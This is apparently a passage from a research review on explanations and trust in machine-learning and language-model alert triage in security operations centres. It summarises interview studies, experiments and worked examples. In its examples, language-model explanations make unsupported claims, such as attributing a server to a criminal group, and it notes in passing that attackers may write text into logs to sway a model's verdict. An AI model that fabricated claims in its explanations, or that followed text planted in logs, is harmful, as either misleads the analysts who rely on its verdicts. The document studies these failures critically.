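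One case began with a successful login to a mail server. The investigating model rated it an attack with a confidence of 0.95, because there had been seven logins to one account from one address within three minutes, too close together for a person typing. The challenger model generated the counterargument that all seven had succeeded and come from inside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The deciding model correctly closed the alert. The first explanation was based on seven real logins, but either an attacker or ordinary software could have produced them.

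On the full set of alerts, AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of the attacks. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches. Most of the improvement in finding attacks probably came from better searching. On a subset with 54 attacks, the investigating model alone found 50, as many as the complete system. The reviewers mainly removed false alarms, which accounted for all 31 verdicts they reversed on the full set. They can't use evidence that wasn't retrieved. In a second scenario, one search returned only the original alert, and all three models dismissed a real attack. Most attack alerts in the main test also came from two kinds of website scanning, so the results provide little evidence about other attacks.

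Another safeguard is to limit what the model may decide. In a later version of the simulated pipeline, Canale sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close the rest only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Whether analysts saw 25 of the 127 detected attacks then depended on the model, and it missed none of them. In three new simulations, it missed four. A confidence threshold is also useful only if the model's stated confidence is meaningful. Small models that Canale had trained for triage stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, so the threshold never stopped them from closing an alert. Attackers may also influence the model's verdict by writing text into logs.

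### Checking one explanation claim by claim

Suppose a reporting model writes six statements about the workstation alert, and the program is in fact the new backup client. The table compares each statement with the records, the detector's behaviour and what actually happened.

| Claim | Evidence in the data | Match with the detector | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is new to this workstation | Process log | Yes: without this feature, the score falls to 0.70 | Yes |
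| Almost no other machine contacts the server | Network log | Yes: without this feature, the score falls to 0.30 | Yes |
| The connections recur every ten minutes | Network log | Yes: without this feature, the score falls to 0.15 | Yes |
| The regular timing alone would have raised the alert | Network log, for the timing only | No: timing alone scores 0.20 | No |
| The server belongs to a known criminal group | None | No: the detector has no such feature | No, it belongs to the backup company |
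| The workstation is infected with malware | Only the detector's verdict | Yes: the detector flagged the connection | No |

The first three claims pass every test. The fourth mentions real timing but misdescribes the detector, which could mislead an engineer into thinking one feature is enough. The fifth has no source, and looking up the server's owner disproves it. The last accurately repeats the detector's verdict, but that verdict is wrong.

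A lenient checker might accept every claim that mentions something in the supplied material. It would reject only the claim about the criminal group and score the report 5 out of 6, or 0.83, which passes DeepFaith's threshold. A strict checker would accept only the three claims that the logs fully support and score it 0.50. The definition of a match therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a vendor that quotes such a score should state both.

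An analyst can't do all this for hundreds of alerts a shift, but software could do much of it. It could open the cited records, mark claims that cite no records, and rescore the alert without each feature described as important. For an investigating model, the last step would mean editing the evidence and running the model again, which takes more work and may be practical only for a sample of alerts. A person or a further search would still have to check the claim of an infection, because the detector's verdict isn't evidence of its own accuracy.

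An analyst who checked all six of these claims would still miss the most useful fact, the IT department's rollout notice, because the explanation doesn't mention it. To find such gaps, the analyst needs a list of the sources the tool searched. If the change records aren't on the list, the analyst knows to check them before disconnecting the workstation.

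## What do analysts need to know, and in what form?

An analyst could resolve the workstation alert faster with the IT department's rollout notice than with any statement about the detector. Researchers have mostly used interviews to find out what else analysts want to see. Interviews show what analysts believe would help, but an analyst can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so only an experiment can establish whether it does.

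### Checking the model and understanding the event

Mink and colleagues spoke to 18 people: seven managers, three security engineers, three researchers, two developers, two analysts and a penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Sixteen used security tools in their work and 12 built them, so the group knew the subject well, but few of them had triage as their main job.

In the interviews, Mink and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their usual tool had unexpectedly flagged something as malicious. They then described four kinds of additional information and asked whether each would help. The first column of numbers shows how many participants said yes, and the next two show how many mentioned each purpose.

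| Explanation | In the workstation case | Helpful | To check the model | To understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | Regular timing raised the score most | 15 | 7 | 5, together with history |
| Prediction confidence | 90% | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Similar examples | Earlier alerts like this one, and their outcomes | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Object history | How the program arrived and what it did before the alert | 16 | 2 | 5, together with features |

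Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was right. A developer, for example, would look for features that the model should not have learned. Nine wanted to learn about the event itself, including which characteristics to look for in the rest of the investigation. Mink and colleagues point out that most technical work on explanations serves the first purpose, checking the model.

The high approval figures are weak evidence of demand, because people easily say yes when an interviewer asks whether more information would be helpful, and nobody used a working tool. Twelve participants also described at least one explanation as unhelpful in some or all cases, and two thought none of the four would meet their needs. The smaller counts come from open conversation, so the zero for confidence means only that nobody mentioned that use.

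Participants disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would investigate by hand whenever the model's confidence was below 70%, and liked having a number that business staff could understand. A researcher said that 72% confidence makes security people nervous, because they want a definite answer. The manager's policy assumes that the percentages are calibrated.

Similar examples appealed to participants because they could reveal problems beyond the current alert. One engineer would investigate both cases if the model had let the same traffic through two weeks earlier, since either the model is inconsistent or the SOC missed an attack. Participants wanted to restrict the examples to their own network and to recent months. A developer had found that examples from everywhere confused people.

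### SHAP and LIME beside a signature

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov compared an alert from a written rule with one from a neural network by showing both to ten staff of one Norwegian SOC. Both alerts were for reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for openings. The rule, written for the widely used detection engine Suricata, fires when one source sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. For the neural network's alert, participants saw its three top features according to SHAP and LIME, a table showing how common each feature value was in the training data, and a short text summarising the table.

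Participants found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand, which is unsurprising since most of them worked with signatures. They rated the two alerts about equally for interpretability and for shortening the analysis, but thought the machine-learning alert required somewhat more of the analyst. The ratings for shortening the analysis are opinions, since nobody timed the participants. Participants saw the SHAP and LIME attributions together with a text summary that all of them liked, so the ratings don't show what the attributions contributed.

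One participant said that the methods pointed to features they would never have thought of checking, but the case used in the study gives reason for caution. The top SHAP feature, with a value of 0.18, was an IPv6 code meaning that nothing follows the header. *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment* (Eriksson, 2022), the thesis behind the paper, prints the underlying data. In that data, the flagged connection did not use the code, and neither did 93,000 of the 93,007 normal connections, so its absence is hardly suspicious. The table for participants gave the value as "Ipv6-no", which reads as if the connection did use the code. If participants were looking at the same connection, the feature ranked most important was worthless as a clue.

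The second feature, a "time to live" of 254, was more informative. It occurred in over 99% of the attacks and 28% of the normal connections. But nearly two thirds of the training connections with that value were normal, because normal connections were much more common than attacks. The value may also be a shortcut, like the one that XSEC's explanations exposed.

Participants had trouble interpreting the numbers. One said an analyst would have little idea whether 0.18 was high or low, and some suggested colours or graphs instead. The table also gave the sum of all SHAP values as 8.2. For a score between 0 and 1, correctly calculated values can't add up to more than 1, so this may be a slip for 0.82. A colour scale would have made the table easier to read but hidden this error.

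Complicated rules give practitioners trouble too, and Mink and colleagues conclude that rules are not strictly easier to interpret than learned models. One researcher in their study checks both rules and models by running them on historical data and looking for false positives. But the conclusion rests on few people. Only two participants described usability problems with rules, while seven found rule-based tools usable and 13 found learned tools hard to use, so the interviews still support a preference for rules overall.

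### Too much detail, or the wrong kind

A manager in the same interviews compared machine learning to a "check engine light", which indicates a problem but not what to do about it. Participants wanted more than that, but they also feared that explanations would overwhelm analysts with information. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade someone to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. One analyst suggested that tools should warn users of possible errors and show any contradictory signals.

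In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 over three months. The survey included screenshots of dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The published findings are mainly quotes from the interviews and include no survey percentages, so the larger survey sample adds little to the evidence.

The interviewees wanted to see the main indicators and immediate steps first, and several would leave feature scores and uncertainty figures for later. They valued context more than a bare percentage. One wanted to know how the tool reached its figure, for example which logs or past incidents supported 92% confidence that a message was phishing. Another complained that a popular detection platform had no information about the organisation it was protecting.

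Rastogi and colleagues propose that trust rises with the amount of explanation up to a point and then falls. They based this curve on trust scores they assigned to interviewees' statements, averaged by the complexity of the explanation. The 20 scores they publish average 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so trust keeps rising. The unpublished scores may show the fall. But several of the "high complexity" statements praise clear action steps, which are not complex, so the scores may reflect how useful an explanation is rather than how complex. The interviews make it plausible that too much detail overloads analysts, but they don't show how much is too much.

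Many analysts also think in terms of incidents, not single alerts, and wanted to see how one alert relates to the next. Rastogi and colleagues give an example with three log entries from one machine: a failed login, a successful switch to the administrator account and a connection to an outside address. Their suggested explanation describes a brute-force login, followed by higher privileges and possible data theft. It is much easier to follow than the log, but it also illustrates the engineer's worry. A single failed login is not evidence of a brute-force attack, and the explanation assigns the activity to a category for the Windows command shell although the log comes from a Unix-type system.

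### What each role asks

In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the nine front-line analysts favoured short summaries, known signs of an attack and direct recommendations. The 11 incident responders preferred explanations that connected alerts across systems. The four senior analysts, who hunt for undetected attacks and refine detection rules, needed to see the model's internals and uncertainty. Four people are too few to establish what senior analysts want, though these needs fit their work.

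What analysts need depends on their experience as well as their role. Several interviewees with three or more years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step guidance, but thought it would help newcomers. Permissions also differ, so a shared explanation could contain data that some of its readers aren't allowed to see. A manager who spoke to Mink and colleagues had a similar concern about customers and wanted to be able to redact details.

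The following table combines the evidence from these studies, with the senior analysts' needs under detection engineering.

| Reader | Question | Evidence that answers it | Fitting format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line analyst | Should I escalate this, and what do I check first? | Program, destination and times; the machine's role; outcomes of similar alerts | A few sentences with links to the records, then one next check |
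| Incident responder | What else happened, and where? | Related alerts, logins and file activity; other machines that contacted the server | A timeline across machines, with every event linked to its log entry |
| Detection engineer | Why did the detector flag this, and will it happen again? | Feature values and attributions; scores after changing a feature; similar events with other verdicts; model version | A detailed view of the alert and a summary of many alerts |
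| Manager | How serious is this, and can I defend our response? | Calibrated probability; affected services; actions taken and their likely cost | A short report in plain language with a timeline |

The manager's row has the least evidence behind it, mainly what a manager and a developer told Mink and colleagues about what business staff can understand.

The Norwegian SOC doesn't fit the table neatly. Eriksson and Grov had expected to hide the details of machine learning from security staff, but many participants wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME revealed. One asked whether the features behind an alert were also important to the model overall. The participants may have been closer to engineers than to front-line analysts. According to Eriksson, they typically spent only about 10% of their working time classifying alerts, and some built tools or maintained the SOC's infrastructure.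 They also had an hour for calm discussion, which analysts don't have in the middle of a shift. A tool should therefore let any user open the engineer's view, even if it shows the short one first.

### Would analysts accept a less accurate detector?

Rastogi and colleagues say in their summary that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. The published interviews provide little support for this broad claim. The closest statement is from one analyst, who said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that experience would show when to rely on it. The analyst was talking about extra information, not choosing between two detectors, and the published interview questions don't include such a choice.

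Eriksson and Grov argue more narrowly that a detector with more false alerts may be preferable if its alerts are easier to analyse. Suppose one detector raises 1,000 false alerts a week that take four minutes each to review, and another raises 1,200 that take three minutes each. The second saves 400 minutes a week, or 100 four-minute reviews. If avoiding one missed attack is worth 500 such reviews, a single additional miss would outweigh that week's saving.

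Experiments are needed to show whether explanations save this much time. Rastogi and colleagues report a simulated test with ten alerts, in which explanations adapted to the reader's role reduced the average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. They give neither the number of participants nor the procedure, so this is weak evidence. They also report that people's trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. This measure would count trusting a confident model as a success even when the model was wrong.

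### The workstation alert rewritten

With the Shapley values calculated earlier, a feature list for the workstation alert would read "regular timing 0.452, rare destination 0.327, newly seen process 0.102". The version below is written for a front-line analyst and uses invented details. The last column shows what the feature list contributes to each part.

| Part | Text on the screen | Linked evidence | From the feature list |
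|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | sync_keys.exe on workstation ACC-14 may be contacting an attacker's server. | Alert record, score 0.90 | Nothing |
| Timing | It contacted 203.0.113.20 18 times between 09:10 and 12:00, always ten minutes apart. | 18 network log entries | "Regular timing" |
| Destination | Only one other machine has contacted this server in 30 days: ACC-09, also in accounts. | Network log search | "Rare destination" |
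| Program | It first ran on this workstation at 09:08 today. | Process log | "Newly seen process" |
| Likelihood | About 9 in 1,000 connections with this score are malicious. | Recalibrated score | Nothing |
| Machine | Its user can approve payments. | Asset register | Nothing |
| Harmless alternatives | Backup and update programs also connect like this. All nine similar alerts in the past 90 days came from new software. | Nine closed cases | Nothing |
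| Next check | Look for the program in the IT department's rollout notices, which this tool has not searched. If it isn't there, escalate. | SOC playbook | Nothing |

The feature list helps determine which facts the tool puts near the top, but it can't provide those facts. The detector received only three yes/no answers, so no attribution method could recover the server's address, the ten-minute interval or the other machine. Those details have to come from the logs. Estimating the likelihood requires a base rate, and judging the machine's importance and identifying harmless explanations require knowledge of the company.

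The screen should also label timing, destination and novelty as the reasons for the detector's alert, and everything else as added context. Otherwise an engineer might think the detector uses program names or payment rights.

The nine closed cases are less reassuring than they look. If 9 in 1,000 such alerts are malicious, nine in a row would be harmless about 92% of the time. An analyst who sees "all nine" may still be tempted to close the tenth without checking, so the next check needs to be as prominent as that count.

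Looking up a rollout notice is a deliberately low-risk check. If the suggestion is wrong, it wastes only a minute, while isolating the workstation could stop the company's payments. A manager told Mink and colleagues that specific instructions are riskier than general explanations because a wrong instruction can make matters worse. Another manager doubted that alerts needed to suggest actions, since his SOC already had playbooks that its leaders regularly reviewed. If the suggested check comes from the playbook, the analyst doesn't get two conflicting instructions.

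The Shapley values should be behind a link for the detection engineer, along with the baseline, the SHAP and model versions, and the detector's score without each feature.

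## Why do analysts distrust or override learned verdicts?

An analyst overrides a detector by acting against its verdict, for example by closing an alert that the detector scored as malicious. Analysts give five kinds of reasons for distrusting verdicts: too many false positives, missing context, unexplained scores, feedback that nobody acts on, and unclear responsibility for mistakes. Explanations can directly fix only the unexplained scores, though they can ease some of the other problems.

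### Alerts that are accurate but harmless

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The paper's title comes from an interviewee who said that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives but that analysts still had to look at them.

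The interviewees used "false positive" for two things. A false alarm has no security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert whose condition was met, but for a legitimate reason. For example, a signature for vulnerable versions of Java correctly finds them in companies that have many of them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. They based this on interviewees' impressions rather than a count, and the interviewee who called benign triggers the usual case worked in a different SOC from the one who gave the 99% figure.

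The distinction between benign triggers and detector errors suits rules and anomaly detectors better than classifiers. When the accounts workstation's new backup program contacts its server, a rule whose conditions are met fires correctly, and an anomaly detector is right that the connection is unusual. A classifier that labels the connection malicious is wrong. The analyst loses the same few minutes in all three cases, but the remedy may differ. A vendor has to fix a poor detector, while a SOC can prevent many benign triggers by supplying facts about its network.

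Those facts often exist but don't reach the analysts. One SOC investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic from a newly installed security tool. The networking team sat at the next desks and knew nothing about it. Another SOC investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a second company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Language models have the same problem. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large, encrypted and ran at night.

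An explanation listing those three features might have helped an analyst recognise the backups at once, but the same alert would have come back the next night. Explanations can help analysts review a false positive faster, but the number of false positives falls only if somebody corrects the detector or gives it the missing facts.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude from their interviewees' complaints that an alert should be reliable, explainable to people who don't know machine learning, analytical (it helps with questions such as whether the activity is still going on), contextual (it includes facts about the network and the business) and transferable (the SOC can adapt the detector to its own environment). They call these qualities REACT. They present the list as advice for machine-learning tools, but only two survey respondents used any, and the interviews concentrated on older intrusion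 detectors and SIEMs. The study is therefore better evidence about security alerts in general than about learned verdicts, although doubts about reliability also limited the use of learned tools in the interviews by Mink and colleagues.

### Scores that analysts misread

Vendors of commercial tools often describe an alert in one sentence and keep the logic behind it secret. One incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that they couldn't have "high respect" for an alert without knowing why it had fired. Analysts thought more highly of the correlation rules they had written for their own networks.

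In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts work with two learned tools on a cyber range, an isolated test network with about 1,000 addresses and simulated users. One tool, a commercial product, classified files from network traffic as malicious or benign. The other, Situ, scored traffic by how unusual it was. For 75 minutes per tool, the researchers infected a machine, stole administrator credentials, moved to a second machine and copied out data, while the analysts tried to work out what was happening and described their thinking aloud.

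Some of the analysts' frustration came from the tools' interfaces, not from machine learning. The commercial tool spread similar content over several pages, and one analyst "fought the GUI the entire hour". Situ showed its active search filters only in the web address, so analysts had to restart the search to change a filter. On a standard 0-to-100 usability scale, where 68 is about average, Situ scored 65 and the commercial tool 57.

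The scores caused other problems. The commercial tool reported 100% confidence for every file, and one analyst reasonably asked why anybody should trust it. With Situ, analysts confused "unusual" with "malicious" and didn't know which unusual events to pursue. One dismissed any event that had transferred little data. The researchers had explained the scores before the test and answered questions, but only one analyst later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. That analyst found the most attack activity with Situ and had the lowest share of false conclusions. Understanding the scores may therefore help, but the evidence comes from only one analyst.

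Analysts using Situ mistook harmless activity for an attack in 57% of their conclusions on average, compared with 28% with the commercial tool. Analysts who misunderstand a score may therefore trust it too readily as well as distrust it. In the survey after the test, the six analysts were still keen to use both tools at work. Oesch and colleagues found no link between experience and performance, but six people are too few to rule one out.

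An explanation can remedy this problem more directly than the others, provided it covers what the score means as well as the features behind it. For Situ, the sentence "This traffic is unusual, but the tool has not assessed whether it is malicious" would address the main error better than a list of feature weights.

### Feedback that doesn't reach the developers

In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) studied a large international financial organisation whose cybersecurity department had its own data scientists. An informal poll suggested that few employees used the available AI tools, so the researchers interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders to find out why.

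Past failures had damaged analysts' trust. A data scientist recalled that after a model nobody had needed performed badly, the analysts "lost a lot of confidence in us". An analyst said some models had created a lot of extra work before the team abandoned them. Another had heard about a model only when it was finished, with no explanation of its purpose.

The organisation collected feedback in regular meetings of analysts, data scientists and managers. But the data scientists suspected that analysts were afraid to admit in these meetings that they didn't use all the models. Analysts were more honest in small talk, and most of the formal feedback came from the most experienced ones. The developers therefore had trouble telling useful models from those that people quietly ignored.

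Analysts who worked with the data scientists had an easier time. According to one data scientist, people who know how a model works can make sense of a sudden rise in alerts, so they are less surprised and less angry. Participants also said that SHAP plots could take analysts too long to interpret, which suggests that analysts learned something from working with the data scientists that they had not learned from the plots. Slavova and Zhauniarovich recommend simpler explanations, a mediator who passes on criticism, feedback forms inside the tools, and reports on what the developers changed in response. They describe the links between causes and distrust as logical but untested. One analyst instead said that colleagues opposed the technology mainly because they feared for their jobs.

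In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) report that close cooperation can overcome scepticism. Two doctoral students spent six months in a company's SOC and built language-model tools with the staff, who went from doubting the tools to using them regularly. The study had no comparison SOC, and the tools helped with tasks such as writing search queries and finding assets, so their adoption is weak evidence about trust in verdicts.

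Explanations can make feedback more specific. "Wrong because every software rollout triggers the new-process feature" is more useful to a developer than "wrong", but the feedback changes nothing unless the developer has the time and authority to act on it.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models, and their main worry was over-reliance, or accepting a machine's verdict when the available evidence should have led them to reject it. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A manager described how over-reliance could develop. People review the model's answers and find them correct, then skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more until the model is making decisions that nobody formally handed over to it. A few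 participants admitted they didn't always check the output.

The researchers gave participants a list of five risks to rate, and over-reliance ranked highest. Participants were therefore more worried about it than about hallucinations or data leaks, but they might not have named it first without the list.

A majority of participants wanted language models to err towards false positives, because a person can discard a false alarm but may never notice a missed attack. This could partly defeat the purpose, since more false alarms mean more reviews, and participants named time pressure and fatigue among the reasons people stop checking.

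Accountability also complicates trust in a model's verdicts. A security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a model makes a mistake, and doubted that a customer hit by ransomware would accept the technology as an excuse. Fear of blame can also make analysts accept alerts they doubt. In the SOCs visited by Alahmadi and colleagues, some analysts who monitored other companies' networks passed on almost anything suspicious to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. An explanation can record the reasons for a decision, but the organisation has to settle who may make the decision and who is accountable for it. An engineer also warned Thurner and colleagues that a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict may increase over-reliance on the model.

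Logs from another SOC suggest that analysts there made the decisions themselves. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to summaries by Thurner and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues, analysts mostly wanted help understanding commands, scripts and system data, and seldom asked for high-stakes decisions. About 31% of the queries concerned the meaning of commands. However, the logs don't show how much the analysts relied on the answers. An analyst who makes the final decision may still base it on GPT-4's answer, for example by closing an alert because GPT-4 described a command as harmless.

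### When is an override right?

In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit-card data from the US retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool had detected the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The security staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Ignoring the alert was clearly a mistake in hindsight, but a fair judgement of an override depends on what the analyst knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

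The workstation alert had a 0.9% probability of being real, above the escalation threshold of about 0.2%. Closing it therefore requires new evidence that is at least 4.5 times as likely to turn up if the program is harmless as if it is malware. A rollout notice that names both the program and its server easily meets that requirement.

An analyst who overrides the verdict and closes the alert because "these alerts are always harmless" will almost always be right, but the override is still a poor decision because the 0.9% already accounts for how rarely these alerts are real.

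### What override rates leave out

None of the interview studies counted overrides, but *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) gives figures for one SOC where an AI companion drafted verdicts on tickets. The companion and the analyst agreed on 72 tickets and flatly disagreed on seven, or 9% of these 79. In all seven, the companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

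Only one of the seven was a clear error by the companion. A computer had contacted a harmless service that looks up public internet addresses. Malware also uses such services, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The companion reported the sample as if it were on the computer, although it also wrote in its draft that no matching process was found there.

The paper treats the analyst's correction as evidence that the analyst stayed vigilant. One caught error is weak evidence of that, because any mistake the companion and the analyst shared would be among the 72 agreements. It is also less clear who was right in the other six cases.

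Even a much larger count of overrides would be hard to interpret, because an analyst may trust a detector and still override it when a notice of a software rollout explains the alert, or distrust it and escalate the alert anyway for fear of a fine. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which also encourages overrides. Analysts can rarely override a verdict of "harmless", since most events with low scores never reach them.

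An override can prevent action on a false alarm or cause a real attack to be missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. When they review every alert instead of 12% of them, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but the share of attacks detected falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. These figures imply that the analysts dismiss about 95% of false alarms and 10% of real alerts.

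The first row of the table applies those rates to a queue of 1,010 alerts, ten of them real. The second row shows a hypothetical analyst who closes the same number of alerts but chooses them badly.

| Analyst | Harmless alerts closed | Real alerts closed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 950 of 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 94% |
| Second | 941 of 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 94% |

Both analysts have the same override rate, although the second missed every attack. To tell them apart, a SOC has to measure separately how often analysts override correct verdicts and how often they override wrong ones, which requires knowing which alerts were real. The SOC can investigate a random sample of closed alerts, but a sample of 100 from the second analyst's 951 closures would contain no attack about a third of the time. Adding simulated attacks to the queue gives a quicker answer, as long as the analysts can't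 recognise them as tests.

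## Do explanations improve analysts' decisions?

An explanation improves triage if analysts who see it escalate more of the real attacks, close more of the harmless alerts, or make equally good decisions in less time. How often analysts agree with the detector or override it doesn't measure whether their decisions improved. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the detector's correct verdicts and rejecting its wrong ones.

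### More agreement, fewer correct decisions

Suppose a detector gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 alerts. The figures below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the detector | 76% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 80% |

With explanations, the analysts accept six more right verdicts and ten more wrong ones. Agreement rises by 16 percentage points, but accuracy falls to 80%, which the detector would have achieved alone. If a is the detector's accuracy, explanations raise the team's accuracy only if

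a × (rise in acceptance of right verdicts) > (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong verdicts)

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Accuracy gives a missed attack and a needless review equal weight. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises how automation research distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. Isolating a healthy workstation because of a false alarm is an error of commission. Overlooking an infected one because the detector raised no alert is an error of omission, which usually does far more harm.

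Analysts can also make correct decisions for the wrong reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own network. The analysts correctly separated true from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their written justifications identified the actual cause. One case was a scheduled vulnerability scan. An analyst who correctly closes that alarm without recognising the scan may also close a similar alarm when an attacker scans the network.

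### An explanation tool that analysts seldom opened

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested explanations in live work in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022). They added TreeSHAP charts to the file-scanning software of an established team of 11 analysts, who took turns handling incidents. A classifier labelled files such as PDFs as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the chart ranked the ten features that most influenced each label.

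The researchers added code that logged clicks and mouse movements over the tool, to avoid interrupting the analysts. Scripts collected viewing times and outcomes from existing records and replaced usernames with aliases. The data covered 36 days before the tool was introduced and 43 days after. Analysts promoted 17 of the 2,834 alerts for further investigation, and the paper analyses only those 17.

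Analysts opened an older explanation display in two of nine promoted cases before the change and the new one in two of eight after it. Cases with an opened explanation took an average of 85 minutes to close before the change and 724 minutes after it, but one case that stayed open for almost a day accounts for the difference.

According to the paper's summary, the tool did not improve decision accuracy, but the researchers had no independent record of which files were malicious, so they measured agreement with the classifier instead. In the four cases where analysts opened an explanation, they agreed with the classifier three times, and the classifier was uncertain the fourth time. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, which would include any attacks missed in triage. The pilot is good evidence that these analysts seldom used the tool, but it provides almost no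 evidence about whether reading the explanations would have helped them.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues give several reasons for the low use. The classifier's verdict appeared on the analysts' main dashboard, while the chart sat in a menu of a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. The analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already. More fundamentally, their work didn't include checking the model. Several detectors often disagreed about a file, and examining the file was quicker than working out why one of them had flagged it.

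Three people who maintained the models were more interested. They wanted to see the classifier's confidence and the part of the file that had triggered each feature. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" meant little to anyone who didn't know the model. Seeing the relevant part of the file would have been useful to the analysts too.

### Wrong reassurance in phishing triage

The largest controlled experiment with security analysts, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. It assigned 167 analysts to three groups. Two groups worked through queues that put the emails flagged by the agent at the top. One of these groups also saw the agent's verdicts, a short rationale for each and a statement of the agent's accuracy, while the other knew nothing about the agent. The third, a control group, saw the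 emails in random order.

Each queue had 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono reversed two of its verdicts in each queue and supplied plausible false rationales. As a result, one malicious email was labeled harmless and one harmless email was labeled malicious. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent, including analysts in the control group, who never saw the agent's verdicts.

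| Email | Agent's verdict | Same verdict, with agent | Same verdict, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The agent's reassurance persuaded analysts whether it was right or wrong. Multiplying these rates by the number of emails of each kind gives about 21 correct decisions out of 25 with the agent, compared with 17 in the control group. Both groups found about 4.1 of the five malicious emails, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

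Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent makes no mistakes and analysts never review the emails it clears. The shorter queue accounts for 83% of the gain. Bono recommends leaving cleared emails unreviewed because analysts tend to agree with the agent's clearances anyway, but they still caught 54% of the wrong ones. If the agent detects 80% of malicious emails, this policy would find about 70% of them, while the same analysts would find about 81% by reviewing the whole queue. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

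The experiment can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the verdicts, because the same group received both. The rationales were in a separate text file, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it.

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of explanations, but with members of the public. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) asked 200 people to sort 80 emails into spam and legitimate mail. Participants always saw the model's verdict, with either no explanation or three or seven of the features that influenced it. Explanations didn't change people's overall accuracy. But when the model missed spam, people were more likely to accept its mistake if they saw more features, especially when the model was right 88% of the time instead of 50%. The researchers had created these mistakes by reversing the model's verdict and keeping the original features,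 so the explanations didn't match the wrong verdicts.

### Four styles of explanation in a security copilot

The effect of an explanation may depend on its form. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four explanation styles in a mock security dashboard. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style in a balanced order, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

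The confidence display used bars and colours. The written rationale was two or three sentences long. The counterfactual display showed what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list, and sometimes let participants adjust the conditions. The hybrid showed a confidence bar with an optional rationale underneath.

| Measure | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
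|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
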